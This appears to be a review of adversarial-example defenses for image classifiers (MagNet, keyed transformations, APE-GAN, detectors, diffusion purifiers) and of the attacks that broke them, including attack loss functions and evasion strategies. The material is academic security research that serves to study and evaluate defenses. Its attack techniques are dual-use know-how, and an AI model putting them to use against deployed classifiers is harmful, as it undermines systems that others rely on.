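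*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) evaluates systems like this by their expected accuracy over the random choice. An image that fools one of eight equally likely autoencoders lowers the expected accuracy on that image from 1 to 7/8, while an image that fools all eight lowers it to 0. Testing a randomized system with an attack that isn't suited to it overstates its robustness.

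Setting $\kappa = 0$ had a similar effect, because low-confidence images transfer poorly and Meng and Chen were measuring transfer between autoencoders. They had a sound reason to avoid high confidence, but the accuracy above 90% on a different autoencoder applies only to images that barely fooled the first one. They presented the experiment as a proof of concept and left better ways of diversifying MagNet to future work. They were less careful in the abstract, where they called MagNet effective in "blackbox and graybox scenarios".

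### Is a trained autoencoder a good secret?

Under Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule in cryptography from an 1883 work by Kerckhoffs, a designer should assume that the attacker knows everything about the system except the key. Meng and Chen's grey-box attacker fits this principle well, since only the parameters are secret. An oblivious attacker doesn't fit it at all, because that attacker doesn't know the defense exists.

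Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to withhold a small amount of information, but ask for a justification. They say that a secret should generally meet two conditions:

- It must be easy to replace. If it leaks, the defender needs an efficient way to generate a new one.
- An attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it.

Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that the defender adds to the network's output. An attacker who knows roughly what the output should be can subtract that from the observed output to recover the vector.

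Carlini and colleagues accept randomness that is drawn afresh for each input, as long as the attacker knows the distribution it comes from. MagNet's random choice therefore qualifies if the defender redraws for every image, since a leaked choice then reveals nothing about the next one. But the tester must assume the attacker knows the options, and a random choice among eight known autoencoders offers only the protection calculated above.

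The same reasoning appears in *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026), which studies attackers who infer what a chip is processing from its power consumption. The defense it tests follows a fixed public rule, so an attacker can apply the rule to their own training data and retrain. In one case, retraining raised the attacker's accuracy from 45.5% to 56.5%. The paper suggests that a new secret pattern for each input would be harder to adapt to.

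MagNet's other secret is the trained parameters, which are easy to replace because the autoencoders are small. Meng and Chen didn't test whether an attacker could learn anything about these parameters from queries.

The cipher analogy has a deeper problem that neither condition covers. An attacker who knows one key of a good cipher learns nothing about messages encrypted with another. MagNet's autoencoders can't be independent in this way, because each must reproduce normal images almost perfectly. An attacker who trains one using the published method gets an autoencoder that behaves much like the defender's, and so may never need the defender's parameters. Replacing a leaked autoencoder also helps little if the old attack works on the new one.

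### Defenses with an explicit key

Taran and colleagues tried to build a defense closer to a real cipher. Their secret key is a random order for the 784 pixels of an image. The developer rearranges the pixels of every training image into this order and trains the classifier on the results. The shuffled images look like noise to a person, but a network can still learn from them because the shuffle is always the same.

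On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack made an ordinary classifier mislabel every test image, but the keyed classifier mislabeled only 8.6%. With the key, the error rate on normal digits rose from 1% to 3%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, the keyed classifier's error rate under three versions of the attack was between 12.1% and 13.5%, barely above its 11.5% on normal images. FGSM, a much simpler attack, raised it to 27.5%.

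Taran and colleagues describe a grey-box attacker who knows everything except the key, has the training data and can query the system. However, they seem to have built their adversarial examples on an ordinary classifier that doesn't shuffle its inputs. If so, they tested an attacker unaware of the defense, and their good results only show that attacks on normal images don't transfer to a classifier that takes shuffled ones. They left gradient-free attacks to future work.

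Shuffling the whole image also destroys a lot of information. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense*, measured 65.2% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images with this defense, compared with 95.5% for an undefended classifier. *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020) proposed dividing the image into small blocks and shuffling only within each block, using the same order every time. With 4×4 blocks, accuracy on normal images was 91.8%. Each block of a colour image then holds 48 numbers, so there are $48! \approx 10^{61}$ possible keys, or about 203 bits.

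To replace one of these keys, the developer has to generate a new random order, which takes no time, and then retrain the classifier on images shuffled with it. Taran and colleagues suggest giving every self-driving car its own key, and accept that this means training a classifier for each car.

Having many possible keys also doesn't guarantee that an attacker needs exactly the right one. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) tests attackers who guess keys at random and others who start from a guess and improve it. According to the paper, conventional attacks fail without the correct key "or a near-correct key". A good cipher has no near-correct keys, because even one wrong bit in the key turns the whole message into gibberish.

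### Attacks that never learned the key

An attacker can do without gradients by sending a slightly changed image to the system, looking at the output, keeping the change if it helped, and repeating this thousands of times. The key stays on the defender's server and does its job on every query, for the attacker as for everyone else. AprilPyone and Kiya tried three attacks that need only the system's output, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel on CIFAR-10. They succeeded on at least 98.8% of images against both the whole-image shuffle and the block shuffle. Against a classifier trained on adversarial examples, which has no secret at all, the same attacks succeeded on 33% to 40%. (At least one of the three, the Square attack, reads the class scores, while Taran and colleagues' definition of the grey-box attacker mentions only the label.)

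None of these attacks extracted the key, so a key can meet both of Carlini and colleagues' conditions and still fail to protect the classifier. An attacker needs the key to read an encrypted message, but can get a wrong label from a classifier without it.

Rusu and colleagues found a way around the key that doesn't rely on queries. Their attacker knows the defended classifier's trained weights but not the key, so they can't compute the secret transformation that comes before it. Instead, they train a substitute. They freeze the classifier $f$, put a new network $h$ in front of it, and adjust only $h$ until the combination labels ordinary training images correctly:

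$$\min_{h} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\text{loss}(f(h(x)), y)\big]$$

The attacker can now follow the gradient through both $h$ and $f$ to build adversarial examples, then use them against the real system. Taran and colleagues had considered this kind of "bypass" and ruled it out because the attacker can't see the shuffled images. Rusu and colleagues didn't need to see those images. They did need the classifier's weights, which Taran and colleagues don't clearly give their attacker.

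Against the block shuffle, this attack reduced accuracy from 97.0% to 0%. The other attacks that Rusu and colleagues tried without the key had left accuracy at 69% for perturbations with a small $L_2$ norm. Those results alone would have made the defense look fairly strong.

They also built their own keyed defense, LINAC, which held up better. For each image, LINAC trains a small network to output the colour of each pixel from its position, then gives the classifier that network's internal activations instead of the image. The key is a 64-bit number that determines the small network's starting parameters and the order in which it sees the pixels. With the right key, the classifier is 93.1% accurate on normal images. Across 100,000 random keys, its accuracy averaged about 30% and peaked at 57%.

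Their results show how much estimated robustness depends on the attacker's effort. The table gives LINAC's accuracy, in percent, against attackers who did not have the key.

| How the attacker built the images | $L_\infty$ budget 8/255 | $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| On an ordinary undefended classifier | 81.9 | 86.1 |
| On ten copies of LINAC with other keys | 75.6 | 83.5 |
| On ten copies altered to give useful gradients | 51.2 | 71.9 |
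| On a classifier trained to resist $L_2$ attacks | 39.2 | 71.9 |
| On all 23 available models | 37.0 | 68.4 |
| With the trained substitute | 35.3 | 61.2 |

LINAC would have scored 82% against an oblivious attacker, more than double its score under the strongest $L_\infty$ attack. Training copies with other keys, the obvious approach against MagNet, helped the attacker only a little, so LINAC's keys do seem to produce usefully different defenses. However, transforming one small CIFAR-10 image takes as much computation as running a very large classifier on it. Rusu and colleagues claim only that LINAC hinders the attacks they tried, not that it is robust.

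The detector from Kaul and colleagues also depends on a secret. It multiplies each pixel value by a power of ten, drops the remaining decimals and rounds to the next prime number below or above, depending on a secret bit for that pixel. A pixel of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so it ends up as 0.37 or 0.41. The detector compares the image's nearest neighbours in this rounded form with its nearest neighbours in the classifier's internal representation, and treats a mismatch as a sign of an attack.

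On CIFAR-10, the detector told adversarial images from clean ones at least 95% of the time for 12 of 13 standard attacks. Kaul and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows the method but not the secret bits, and who tries to make the two sets of neighbours match for whatever bits are likely. They call this attacker white-box, but not knowing the bits makes the attacker closer to grey-box in MagNet's sense. Accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% across three datasets, which is still fairly good, but the detector makes several times as many mistakes when the attacker takes it into account.

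### Random choice among keyed models

Early keyed defenses were mainly vulnerable to query attacks, and random choice helped against these. AprilPyone and Kiya first tried a vote among nine models with different keys, which reduced the success rate of query attacks to below 9%. But the class probabilities shown to users came from only one of the nine models, so the attacks relied on scores from a model that didn't decide the label by itself.

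Iijima and colleagues instead used four keyed models and averaged the outputs of three or four of them, chosen at random for each query. Under the Square attack, this system kept 76.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.5% when they always averaged all four. The random choice makes the scores fluctuate, so the attacker can't easily tell whether a change to the image helped. An attacker could counter this by repeating each query and averaging the answers, which the standard version of the attack doesn't do.

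Iijima and colleagues report that their system outperforms the best classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with 76.3% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 71.1%. The comparison is unfair because the attacker knew everything about the leaderboard's classifiers but didn't have the keys to their system. Without the keys, one of AutoAttack's gradient attacks left accuracy at 98.2%, the same as on normal images. Iijima and colleagues didn't test Rusu and colleagues' substitute attack, although it had defeated the same kind of block shuffle two years earlier.

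They did, however, run a version of the test that was missing from the MagNet paper, in which the attacker knows several members of the collection and attacks them together. Iijima, Tanaka and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Security against Adversarial Examples Using a Random Ensemble*, give the success rate of a gradient attack when some of the four keys have leaked:

| Leaked keys | Attack success, all four models used (%) | Attack success, random choice (%) |
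|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2.24 | 2.73 |
| 2 | 97.25 | 71.74 |
| 4 | 100.00 | 99.90 |

An attacker with one key rarely succeeds, much like the attacker in Meng and Chen's experiment who fooled one autoencoder but faced a different one. With two keys, the attack usually succeeds even against random choice. With all four, random choice protects only one image in a thousand.

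## How was MagNet defeated?

Meng and Chen's grey-box defense relied on the attacker not having the defender's autoencoders. In November 2017, Carlini and Wagner showed that attackers can train their own autoencoders and use them just as effectively. In 2018, Lu and colleagues bypassed MagNet with images built against the undefended classifier, without using any knowledge of the defense.

### Thirty-two homemade autoencoders

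Carlini and Wagner used Meng and Chen's grey-box setting, in which the attacker knows everything about the defense except its trained parameters and so can train a copy of it. In the slides for their talk, Meng and Chen also let the attacker know which defenses the defender might choose from, but not which one the defender will use until run time. Carlini and Wagner didn't use that extra knowledge.

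The defender had 16 autoencoders, twice as many as in Meng and Chen's own experiment, and picked a reformer at random. The attacker trained another 32 to stand in for the defender's detectors and reformers, then looked for one image that would get past all of them at once:

$$\min_{\delta} \; \Big( c\,\ell_c(x') + d\,\ell_d(x') + \|\delta\|_2^2 \Big), \qquad x' = x + \delta$$

The squared distortion keeps the image close to the original, as in the ordinary attack. The classifier loss $\ell_c$ and the detector loss $\ell_d$ are

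$$\ell_c(x') = \sum_j \max\big(\max\{Z(R_j(x'))_i : i \neq t\} - Z(R_j(x'))_t,\; -\kappa\big)$$

$$\ell_d(x') = \sum_j \max\big(D_j(x') - \tau_j,\; 0\big)$$

Here $R_j$ is one of the attacker's reformers, $D_j(x')$ is the score one of the attacker's detectors gives the image, and $\tau_j$ is that detector's threshold.

The classifier loss is the ordinary attack's loss, except that the attacker computes the logits on the reformed image instead of the raw one and sums the result over all the reformers. Suppose there are three reformers, $\kappa = 1$, and the attacker wants a 3 classified as a 7. The logit for 7 trails the highest other logit by 4 after the first reformer and by 1 after the second, but leads by 2 after the third. The three terms are 4, 1 and −1, because a lead larger than $\kappa$ doesn't lower the loss any further. Minimizing the loss therefore focuses the attack on the two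 reformers after which the classifier still gives the right answer.

Each detector that accepts the image adds zero to the detector loss. If three detectors each have a threshold of 1.8 and measure reconstruction errors of 2.3, 1.9 and 1.7, the loss is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.6, and gradient descent changes the image to lower the two high errors. Meng and Chen had left the detectors out of their own grey-box test, but accounting for them only required adding this sum to the attack's loss.

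The constants $c$ and $d$ weight the two losses relative to the distortion, and the attacker finds both by binary search. If $d$ is too small, the image gets the wrong label but a detector rejects it. The search may get past the detectors without ever changing the label if $d$ is too large.

An image that only just fools the attacker's copies might fail on the defender's, so Carlini and Wagner added a margin for both the classifier and the detectors. They set $\kappa = 1$, which requires the wrong label to score slightly higher than any other. They also chose detector thresholds that reject 1% of normal images, while the defender's reject only 0.1%. With 5,000 held-out digits, the attacker's threshold is about the 50th-largest reconstruction error and the defender's is about the fifth-largest. An image that passes the attacker's stricter detector therefore usually has an error well below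 the defender's threshold.

Each search ran for 10,000 steps of gradient descent. Carlini and Wagner did not tune the number of autoencoders, $\kappa$ or the threshold, and they expect that tuning would lower the distortion further. The attacker did all the work on the copies and never had to test attempts on the defender's system.

### 99% and 100%

Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, choosing one of the nine wrong classes at random as the target for each image. This is harder than the task Meng and Chen had set, in which any wrong label counted as a success. The attack succeeded 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. In a grid of examples showing attempts to have each MNIST digit classified as every other digit, the only failure was a 7 with 6 as its target.

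MagNet increased the mean $L_2$ distortion the attack needed by 37% on MNIST, from 1.64 to 2.25, and by 50% on CIFAR-10, from 0.30 to 0.45. If the distortion were spread evenly over the image, each value would change by about 20 levels out of 255 instead of 15 on MNIST, and by 2.1 instead of 1.4 on CIFAR-10. Even with this increase, a CIFAR-10 photograph would still look like the original.

In Meng and Chen's experiment, images built on one autoencoder failed more than 90% of the time against a different one. Carlini and Wagner's attack transferred better because it built each image to fool 32 networks at once. Such an image can't rely on the quirks of a single network. It has to exploit something all 32 share, which another network trained in the same way will probably have too. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work which found that fooling several local models at once makes adversarial examples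 transfer better. They don't report a run with fewer copies, so it's unclear whether the attack needed all 32.

Carlini and Wagner's attacker did not know which autoencoder the defender would pick at random. The random choice gave little protection, though, because an attacker could feasibly fool every possible version of the defense. Meng and Chen had also assumed that this was infeasible.

Carlini and Wagner's copies of MagNet may have differed from the originals. For MNIST, they used Meng and Chen's public code and trained the models themselves. That code didn't include the CIFAR-10 defense or classifier, so they re-implemented both from the paper's description. They mention only the 0.1% limit for the defender's detectors, whereas Meng and Chen had allowed 0.5% and 1% on CIFAR-10. If Carlini and Wagner used 0.1% there too, their detectors were more lenient than the originals and easier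 to get past. They also don't say whether they trained the defender's autoencoders with the loss that rewards disagreement.

None of this is likely to change the conclusion that MagNet was defeated. The MNIST result doesn't depend on the re-implementation, and Meng and Chen had themselves found that the reformer offered no protection on CIFAR-10 once the attacker had the right autoencoder. The details matter more for the exact distortion figures, since stricter detectors might have raised the 0.45 figure somewhat.

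### APE-GAN

The same paper also broke APE-GAN, a purifier that Carlini and Wagner hadn't planned to attack but noticed was very similar to MagNet. *APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) replaced the autoencoder with a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator is trained to turn an adversarial image back into the clean original, and the discriminator is trained to tell the generator's outputs from real clean images. The generator's loss weights the squared pixel error by 0.7 and the term for fooling the discriminator by 0.3.

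Unlike MagNet, APE-GAN trains on adversarial examples, all made with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack. Shen and colleagues found that it also worked against attacks not used in training. Under Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack, APE-GAN cut the classifier's error rate from 100% to 1.5% on MNIST and from 100% to 30.5% on CIFAR-10, where the classifier already misclassified 20.2% of clean photographs. On ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, the error rate fell from 99.7% to 26.1%.

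Shen and colleagues call these attacks white-box, but they define the term as complete access to the target classifier, and they describe no attack that runs through the generator. The attacker was therefore oblivious in the terms used here. The attack also used its most fragile setting, $\kappa = 0$. Shen and colleagues warn that the adversarial images must be stored as decimal numbers, because rounding the pixels to 256 levels "seriously degrades the quality". A trained purifier should be able to stop an attack that rounding can damage.

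Another warning sign in their results was that the MNIST generator had partly learned to undo one particular size of attack. They trained it on FGSM images with a budget of 0.3, and at that budget the error rate with the defense was 2.8%. At 0.4 it rose to 21.0%, although the undefended classifier's error rate barely changed (from 96.3% to 98.0%).

Shen and colleagues released their code and trained models and wrote that "we welcome new attacks to break our defense". Carlini and Wagner didn't need a new one. They ran their standard attack through the whole pipeline, which only required replacing $Z(x')$ with $Z(G(x'))$, where $G$ is the generator:

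$$\ell(x') = \max\big(\max\{Z(G(x'))_i : i \neq t\} - Z(G(x'))_t,\; 0\big)$$

The attack succeeded on every image in both datasets. Unlike the attack on MagNet, it was white-box, because the attacker had the generator itself. The attack therefore used no extra copies and no safety margin. Shen and colleagues hadn't asked for their parameters to stay secret.

Carlini and Wagner then measured what the generator did to the attacked images. The adversarial examples were on average 4.3 away from the originals, while the generator's "cleaned" versions were 5.8 away. The purifier was making the images worse. In the printed examples, faint lines that the attack had added became darker after cleaning. (The 4.3 is about twice the distortion in the paper's main MNIST result, as it would be if pixels ran from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1. The paper doesn't explain the difference.)

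A little calculus, not in the paper, shows why an attack would do this. A small change $\delta$ to the input changes the generator's output by roughly $J\delta$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the output pixels with respect to the input pixels. The attacker tries to keep $\delta$ small, but the classifier receives an image changed by $J\delta$. If the generator doubles changes in some direction, the attacker needs only half as large a change in that direction to get the same effect. Gradient descent on the combined system finds such directions, provided they also push the classifier toward the wrong label. The generator learned to shrink the changes that FGSM makes to an image, but its training didn't prevent it from enlarging others. Some of the 5.8 must be ordinary reconstruction error, which the generator would add to any image, and Carlini and Wagner don't report how much.

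Their third target was a defense that changes the classifier itself, by training it on noisy images and capping the output of each neuron. They conclude that all three give "approximately the same increase in robustness", about 30%. Their own figures are more varied:

| Defense | Dataset | Mean $L_2$ distortion, no defense | Mean $L_2$ distortion, with defense | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MagNet | MNIST | 1.64 | 2.25 | 37% |
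| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 50% |
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.17 | 6% |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 67% |
| Noisy training and capped neurons | MNIST | 2.04 | 2.58 | 26% |
| Noisy training and capped neurons | CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 20% |

The six increases average 35%, so 30% summarizes the whole table reasonably well, but it understates MagNet's increase on both datasets. Distortions in different rows aren't directly comparable because the undefended baselines differ too. The MagNet figures are also the only ones from an attacker without the defense's parameters. A white-box attacker could optimize against the actual autoencoder instead of 32 stand-ins, and would presumably have needed less distortion.

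### An attack that ignored MagNet

After November 2017, someone could still have argued that MagNet might be a good defense for anyone who could keep its existence secret. Carlini and Wagner's attacker knew about the autoencoders, and their original attack, which targeted the classifier alone, still mostly failed against MagNet.

Lu and colleagues tested this with an attack from *EAD* (2017), which generalizes Carlini and Wagner's $L_2$ attack by adding a penalty on the $L_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels:

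$$\text{minimize } \; c \cdot f(x') + \|x' - x\|_2^2 + \beta \, \|x' - x\|_1$$

The function $f$ is the usual loss on the logits, including the confidence setting $\kappa$. With $\beta = 0$, this is exactly Carlini and Wagner's attack. When $\beta$ is positive, after every gradient step the attack resets each pixel that has moved by no more than $\beta$ to its original value, and moves every other pixel $\beta$ closer to its original value. If $\beta = 0.1$ and a step would leave three pixels changed by 0.25, 0.08 and −0.04, the resulting changes are 0.15, 0 and 0. Over many steps, this concentrates the attack on the pixels that most affect the classifier's output.

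Lu and colleagues built untargeted adversarial examples on the undefended classifier, using 1,000 correctly classified test images from each dataset, then tested them on the same classifier protected by MagNet. They tried confidence levels up to 40 on MNIST and up to 100 on CIFAR-10, in steps of 5. At its best setting, Carlini and Wagner's attack got 10% of images past MagNet on MNIST and 52% on CIFAR-10. The $L_1$-based attack got 90.2% past on MNIST and 79.8% on CIFAR-10.

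Lu and colleagues' copy of MagNet was weaker than the original on CIFAR-10, as its failures against the older attack show, so the CIFAR-10 result probably overstates how badly the original would have done. But a weaker copy can't easily explain the gap on MNIST. At $\kappa = 15$, the copy stopped 90% of the older attack's images and only 9.7% of the new attack's.

Lu and colleagues also ran the attack against stronger versions of MagNet. One was their MNIST version with the added divergence detectors. Others, on both datasets, used larger autoencoders, with 256 filters per layer instead of 3. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network slides across the image. The table gives the highest success rate of the $L_1$-based attack against each version.

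| Version of MagNet | MNIST (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 90.2 | 79.8 |
| Divergence detectors added | 55.6 | already in the default |
| Larger autoencoders | 94.3 | 93.7 |
| Both changes | 66.3 | not applicable |

The extra detectors helped a lot, but more than half of the images still got through. On both datasets, the larger autoencoders made MagNet better at stopping Carlini and Wagner's attack but worse at stopping this one. A developer who had tuned MagNet against only the older attack would have chosen the larger networks and ended up with a weaker defense against the newer one.

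Lu and colleagues considered whether the attack worked because Meng and Chen had trained the autoencoders with squared error, which is closely related to $L_2$ distance. They retrained the autoencoders to minimize absolute error instead, and the attack still worked.

Lu and colleagues' explanation is that removing unnecessary changes leaves a sharper perturbation that transfers better. This is plausible for the reformer, because a small autoencoder smooths away faint changes spread across an image more easily than a strong change to a few pixels. It's less clear why the detectors missed these images, whose $L_2$ distortion was nearly twice that of the older attack on MNIST (2.80 against 1.48) and over six times as large on CIFAR-10 (0.81 against 0.13). The autoencoder may reproduce much of the concentrated change, which would keep the reconstruction error small despite the large distortion.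 Lu and colleagues don't report the reconstruction errors that would settle this.

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* found a related weakness in a separate test. Attacks that caused little distortion on CIFAR or Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) produced images with reconstruction errors similar to those of clean images. The review recommends a better denoiser for these attacks and for attacks based on $L_0$, $L_1$ and $L_2$.

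(The distortion figures from Lu and colleagues need some caution. For the most successful attack on MNIST, they list a mean $L_1$ distortion of 0.43 and a mean $L_2$ distortion of 2.80. This is impossible if both are in the same units, because the $L_1$ norm of a change is never smaller than its $L_2$ norm.)

Knowing about the defense still helped an attacker. Carlini and Wagner's grey-box attack produced a chosen wrong label on at least 99% of images, with mean $L_2$ distortions of 2.25 and 0.45. The oblivious attack succeeded less often and needed distortions of 2.80 and 0.81, even though any wrong label counted as success. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained different copies of MagNet.

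Lu and colleagues report the best result across many settings, which arguably helped the attacker. Someone who had never heard of MagNet wouldn't know that a confidence level of $\kappa = 15$ works better than 0 or 40. But an attacker whose first image fails can try another level without learning why it failed.

The oblivious attack contradicts a different claim from the grey-box one. Carlini and Wagner showed that keeping the autoencoders' parameters secret doesn't protect the classifier. Lu and colleagues showed that keeping the whole defense secret doesn't either, at least for the copies they trained. Meng and Chen had reported their best results in this second setting and conjectured that those results would carry over to other attacks. *EAD* appeared in September 2017, four months after MagNet, and presented a general-purpose attack that worked on undefended classifiers and on defensive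 distillation. MagNet's success against ten earlier attacks was a poor predictor of its performance against *EAD*.

### Did Meng and Chen respond?

Neither of them seems to have published a reply. The closest thing to one is an acknowledgement in which Lu and colleagues thank Meng for explaining how to train MagNet and for suggesting ways to make it more robust. The strengthened versions in the table above came from his suggestions.

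Chen returned to the subject within two months of Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet. In *Less is More*, Liu, Chen and Chen (2018) cite MagNet as an example of a defense that modifies the input. They write that such defenses, and those that change the network, "are often not robust". They propose a detector that compares the outputs of two classifiers, one trained on all the data and the other trained after removing ambiguous images, and treats a large difference as a sign of an attack. With a threshold that accepts 98% of normal digits, it caught 99.26% of adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's attack on MNIST at $\kappa = 0$. They left to future work whether an attacker who knows about the detector could evade it.

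Hao Chen's publication list, which runs to 2025, contains no defense of MagNet. It includes five papers from 2020 to 2025 whose titles mention transferability or transfer-based attacks, and four of these are about making adversarial examples transfer better.

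## How much protection remains once the attacker knows about the defense?

On MNIST, MagNet correctly handled over 99% of the images from most oblivious attacks, but only about 1% of those from an attacker who had trained copies of MagNet. Running an oblivious attacker and an aware one against the same defense is the best way to find out whether other defenses lose as much. In studies that did this, detectors from 2017 kept very little of their protection. Some recent purifiers keep much more, but they are harder to attack properly, so their scores are less certain.

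### Ten detectors from 2017

Carlini and Wagner ran this comparison in their study of ten detectors. One detector, by Grosse and colleagues, gives a digit classifier an eleventh class for adversarial images, trained on examples. Carlini and Wagner trained this detector on images from their own attack, then built new adversarial images against the original ten-class network. The detector caught 98.5% of them, and the network labeled half of the rest correctly.

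An attacker who knows about the eleventh class can still use the ordinary targeted attack, run on the eleven-class network with a target such as "7". The network outputs "7" only if "adversarial" scores lower, so a successful attack also avoids detection. The attack succeeded on every image, with a mean $L_2$ distortion of 2.26, 10% more than the 2.05 for the undefended network.

An attacker who did not have the detector's parameters developed the attack on a copy trained on the other half of the training data, and succeeded 98% of the time with a distortion of 5.3. With two undefended networks, the same success rate required a distortion of 5.1, so the detector added 4%. Keeping the parameters secret more than doubled the distortion the attacker needed, but it would have done so without the detector too.

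As with MagNet, some of the ten defenses looked weaker against a different attack, even one that made no attempt to evade them. Metzen and colleagues attached a small detection network to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier. It caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM. Against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, which still ignored the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of normal photographs.

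The table shows the defenses with results for both attackers.

| Defense | Dataset | Result against the oblivious attack | Mean $L_2$ distortion for the aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleventh class | MNIST | 98.5% caught | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 98% caught | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 81% caught, 28% false positives | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Density of inner activations | MNIST | caught, no rate given | 2.05 → 3.81 |
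| Random dropout | MNIST | 75% caught | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Random dropout | CIFAR-10 | 95% caught | about 5 times larger, to 1.1 |
| 3×3 blur | MNIST | 80% no longer mislabeled | no increase |

The dropout detector, by Feinman and colleagues, did best. It runs an image through the classifier about 30 times with random neurons switched off, and rejects the image if the outputs disagree too much. Carlini and Wagner's first attack designed with knowledge of the detector added this disagreement score to the loss, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the attack's failures to the loss, whose terms varied so much in size that no single constant could balance them. Their second attack sampled several versions of the network with different neurons switched off and looked for one image that fooled them all, which succeeded 98% of the time.

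If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after their first attempt to evade the dropout detector, it would have been reported as catching most attacks by an attacker who knows about it. They still judged it the only one of the ten detectors they tested that was not completely broken, because the attacker has to fool every random version of the network, which is about as hard as a transfer attack. On CIFAR-10, though, evading it took five times as much distortion, which was still too little to see.

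### The blank border of MNIST

One of the ten detectors relied on a real difference between normal and adversarial digits, but that difference had little to do with adversarial examples in general. Hendrycks and Gimpel used principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. On MNIST, adversarial images have far more weight on the last patterns than normal digits do, and the detector used this to catch oblivious attacks.

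Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the blank border around MNIST digits, where pixels are almost always exactly zero. The last patterns consist mostly of these pixels. The final 74 of the 784 together account for less than $10^{-30}$ of the variance in the training set, so even a tiny change to the border stands out clearly. Nothing in an ordinary attack prevents it from changing the border, and it usually makes some of those pixels slightly positive.

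The detector was in effect checking for specks in the margin. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between normal and adversarial images. On MNIST, an attacker who knows what the detector measures can change only the earlier patterns and leave the last ones alone. They found that the resulting images evade the detector and that this restriction doesn't make an ordinary convolutional network harder to attack.

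### Why knowing about a blur makes it useless

The blur in the table, which replaces each pixel with the average of the 3×3 block around it, is the simplest example of how an aware attack gets past a purifier. An oblivious attacker could beat the blur only by raising the confidence setting until the distortion was three times larger. An aware attacker treated the blur as one more layer of the network and needed no extra distortion.

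Suppose an attack changes neighbouring pixels by +9 and −9 grey levels in a checkerboard pattern. Every 3×3 block contains five pixels of one sign and four of the other, so the blur reduces the change to one level. If the attack instead raises a whole patch by 9 levels, the blur leaves that change intact inside the patch. The bare classifier may respond to both patterns, so an attacker using its gradient has no reason to prefer the patch. The gradient through the blur gives the checkerboard almost no weight, so an attacker using that gradient puts the distortion into changes that survive the blur.

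How much an attacker gains from knowing about a purifier depends on which other changes to the image would still fool the classifier after purification. Blurring left many such changes available. A better purifier has to remove nearly every small change that could alter the label, while leaving enough of the image for the classifier to recognize.

### Diffusion purifiers

Many purifiers since 2022 have used diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. DiffPure, introduced by Nie and colleagues in 2022, applies this to defense. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the incoming image and then has the diffusion model remove it. At noise level $t$, the noisy image is

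$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\, x' + \sqrt{1 - \bar{\alpha}_t}\, \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\bar{\alpha}_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ increases. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and $\bar{\alpha}_t = 0.9$. An attacker's change of 8 grey levels out of 255 shrinks slightly, from 0.063 to 0.060, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. The noise is about five times larger than the attack, and the model should remove both together. More noise drowns the attack more thoroughly but also destroys more of the picture. The attack isn't gone, however, and thousands of small changes that all push the classifier the same way can still have an effect.

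An aware attacker needs the gradient through this whole process. *DiffAttack* (2023) lists three obstacles: gradients that vanish or explode over many steps, the memory needed to store every step, and the randomness. Attackers deal with the randomness by averaging the gradient over several purifications of the same image, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT). If $T_h$ is the purifier with its $h$-th draw of noise, the attacker uses

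$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}\big[f(T(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla_x f(T_h(x))$$

Nie and colleagues avoided the memory problem with the adjoint method, which computes an approximate gradient without storing the intermediate steps. Under this attack, DiffPure kept 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The attack was designed with knowledge of the defense, which made the test more careful than most. But *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned the result because the adjoint method depends on the quality of a numerical solver, and *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a rival purifier, also found the existing tests of DiffPure insufficient.

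Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute the exact gradient with much less memory. They save only the image and the noise at each step, then work backwards, recomputing one step at a time. Under their attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 45.69% when it purified each image once and 42.75% when it averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications. At least 25 points of the original figure therefore came from the weakness of the original attack.

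Tests can also overstate an attack's success. *DiffAttack* had reported 46.88% accuracy for the same type of purifier. When Du and colleagues ran its attack and rescored the images with their own procedure, accuracy was 55.49% with one purification and 61.57% with 50. They warn that an attack looks too successful if the tester counts it as a success the first time a random purification fails, since the same image may be classified correctly after another purification.

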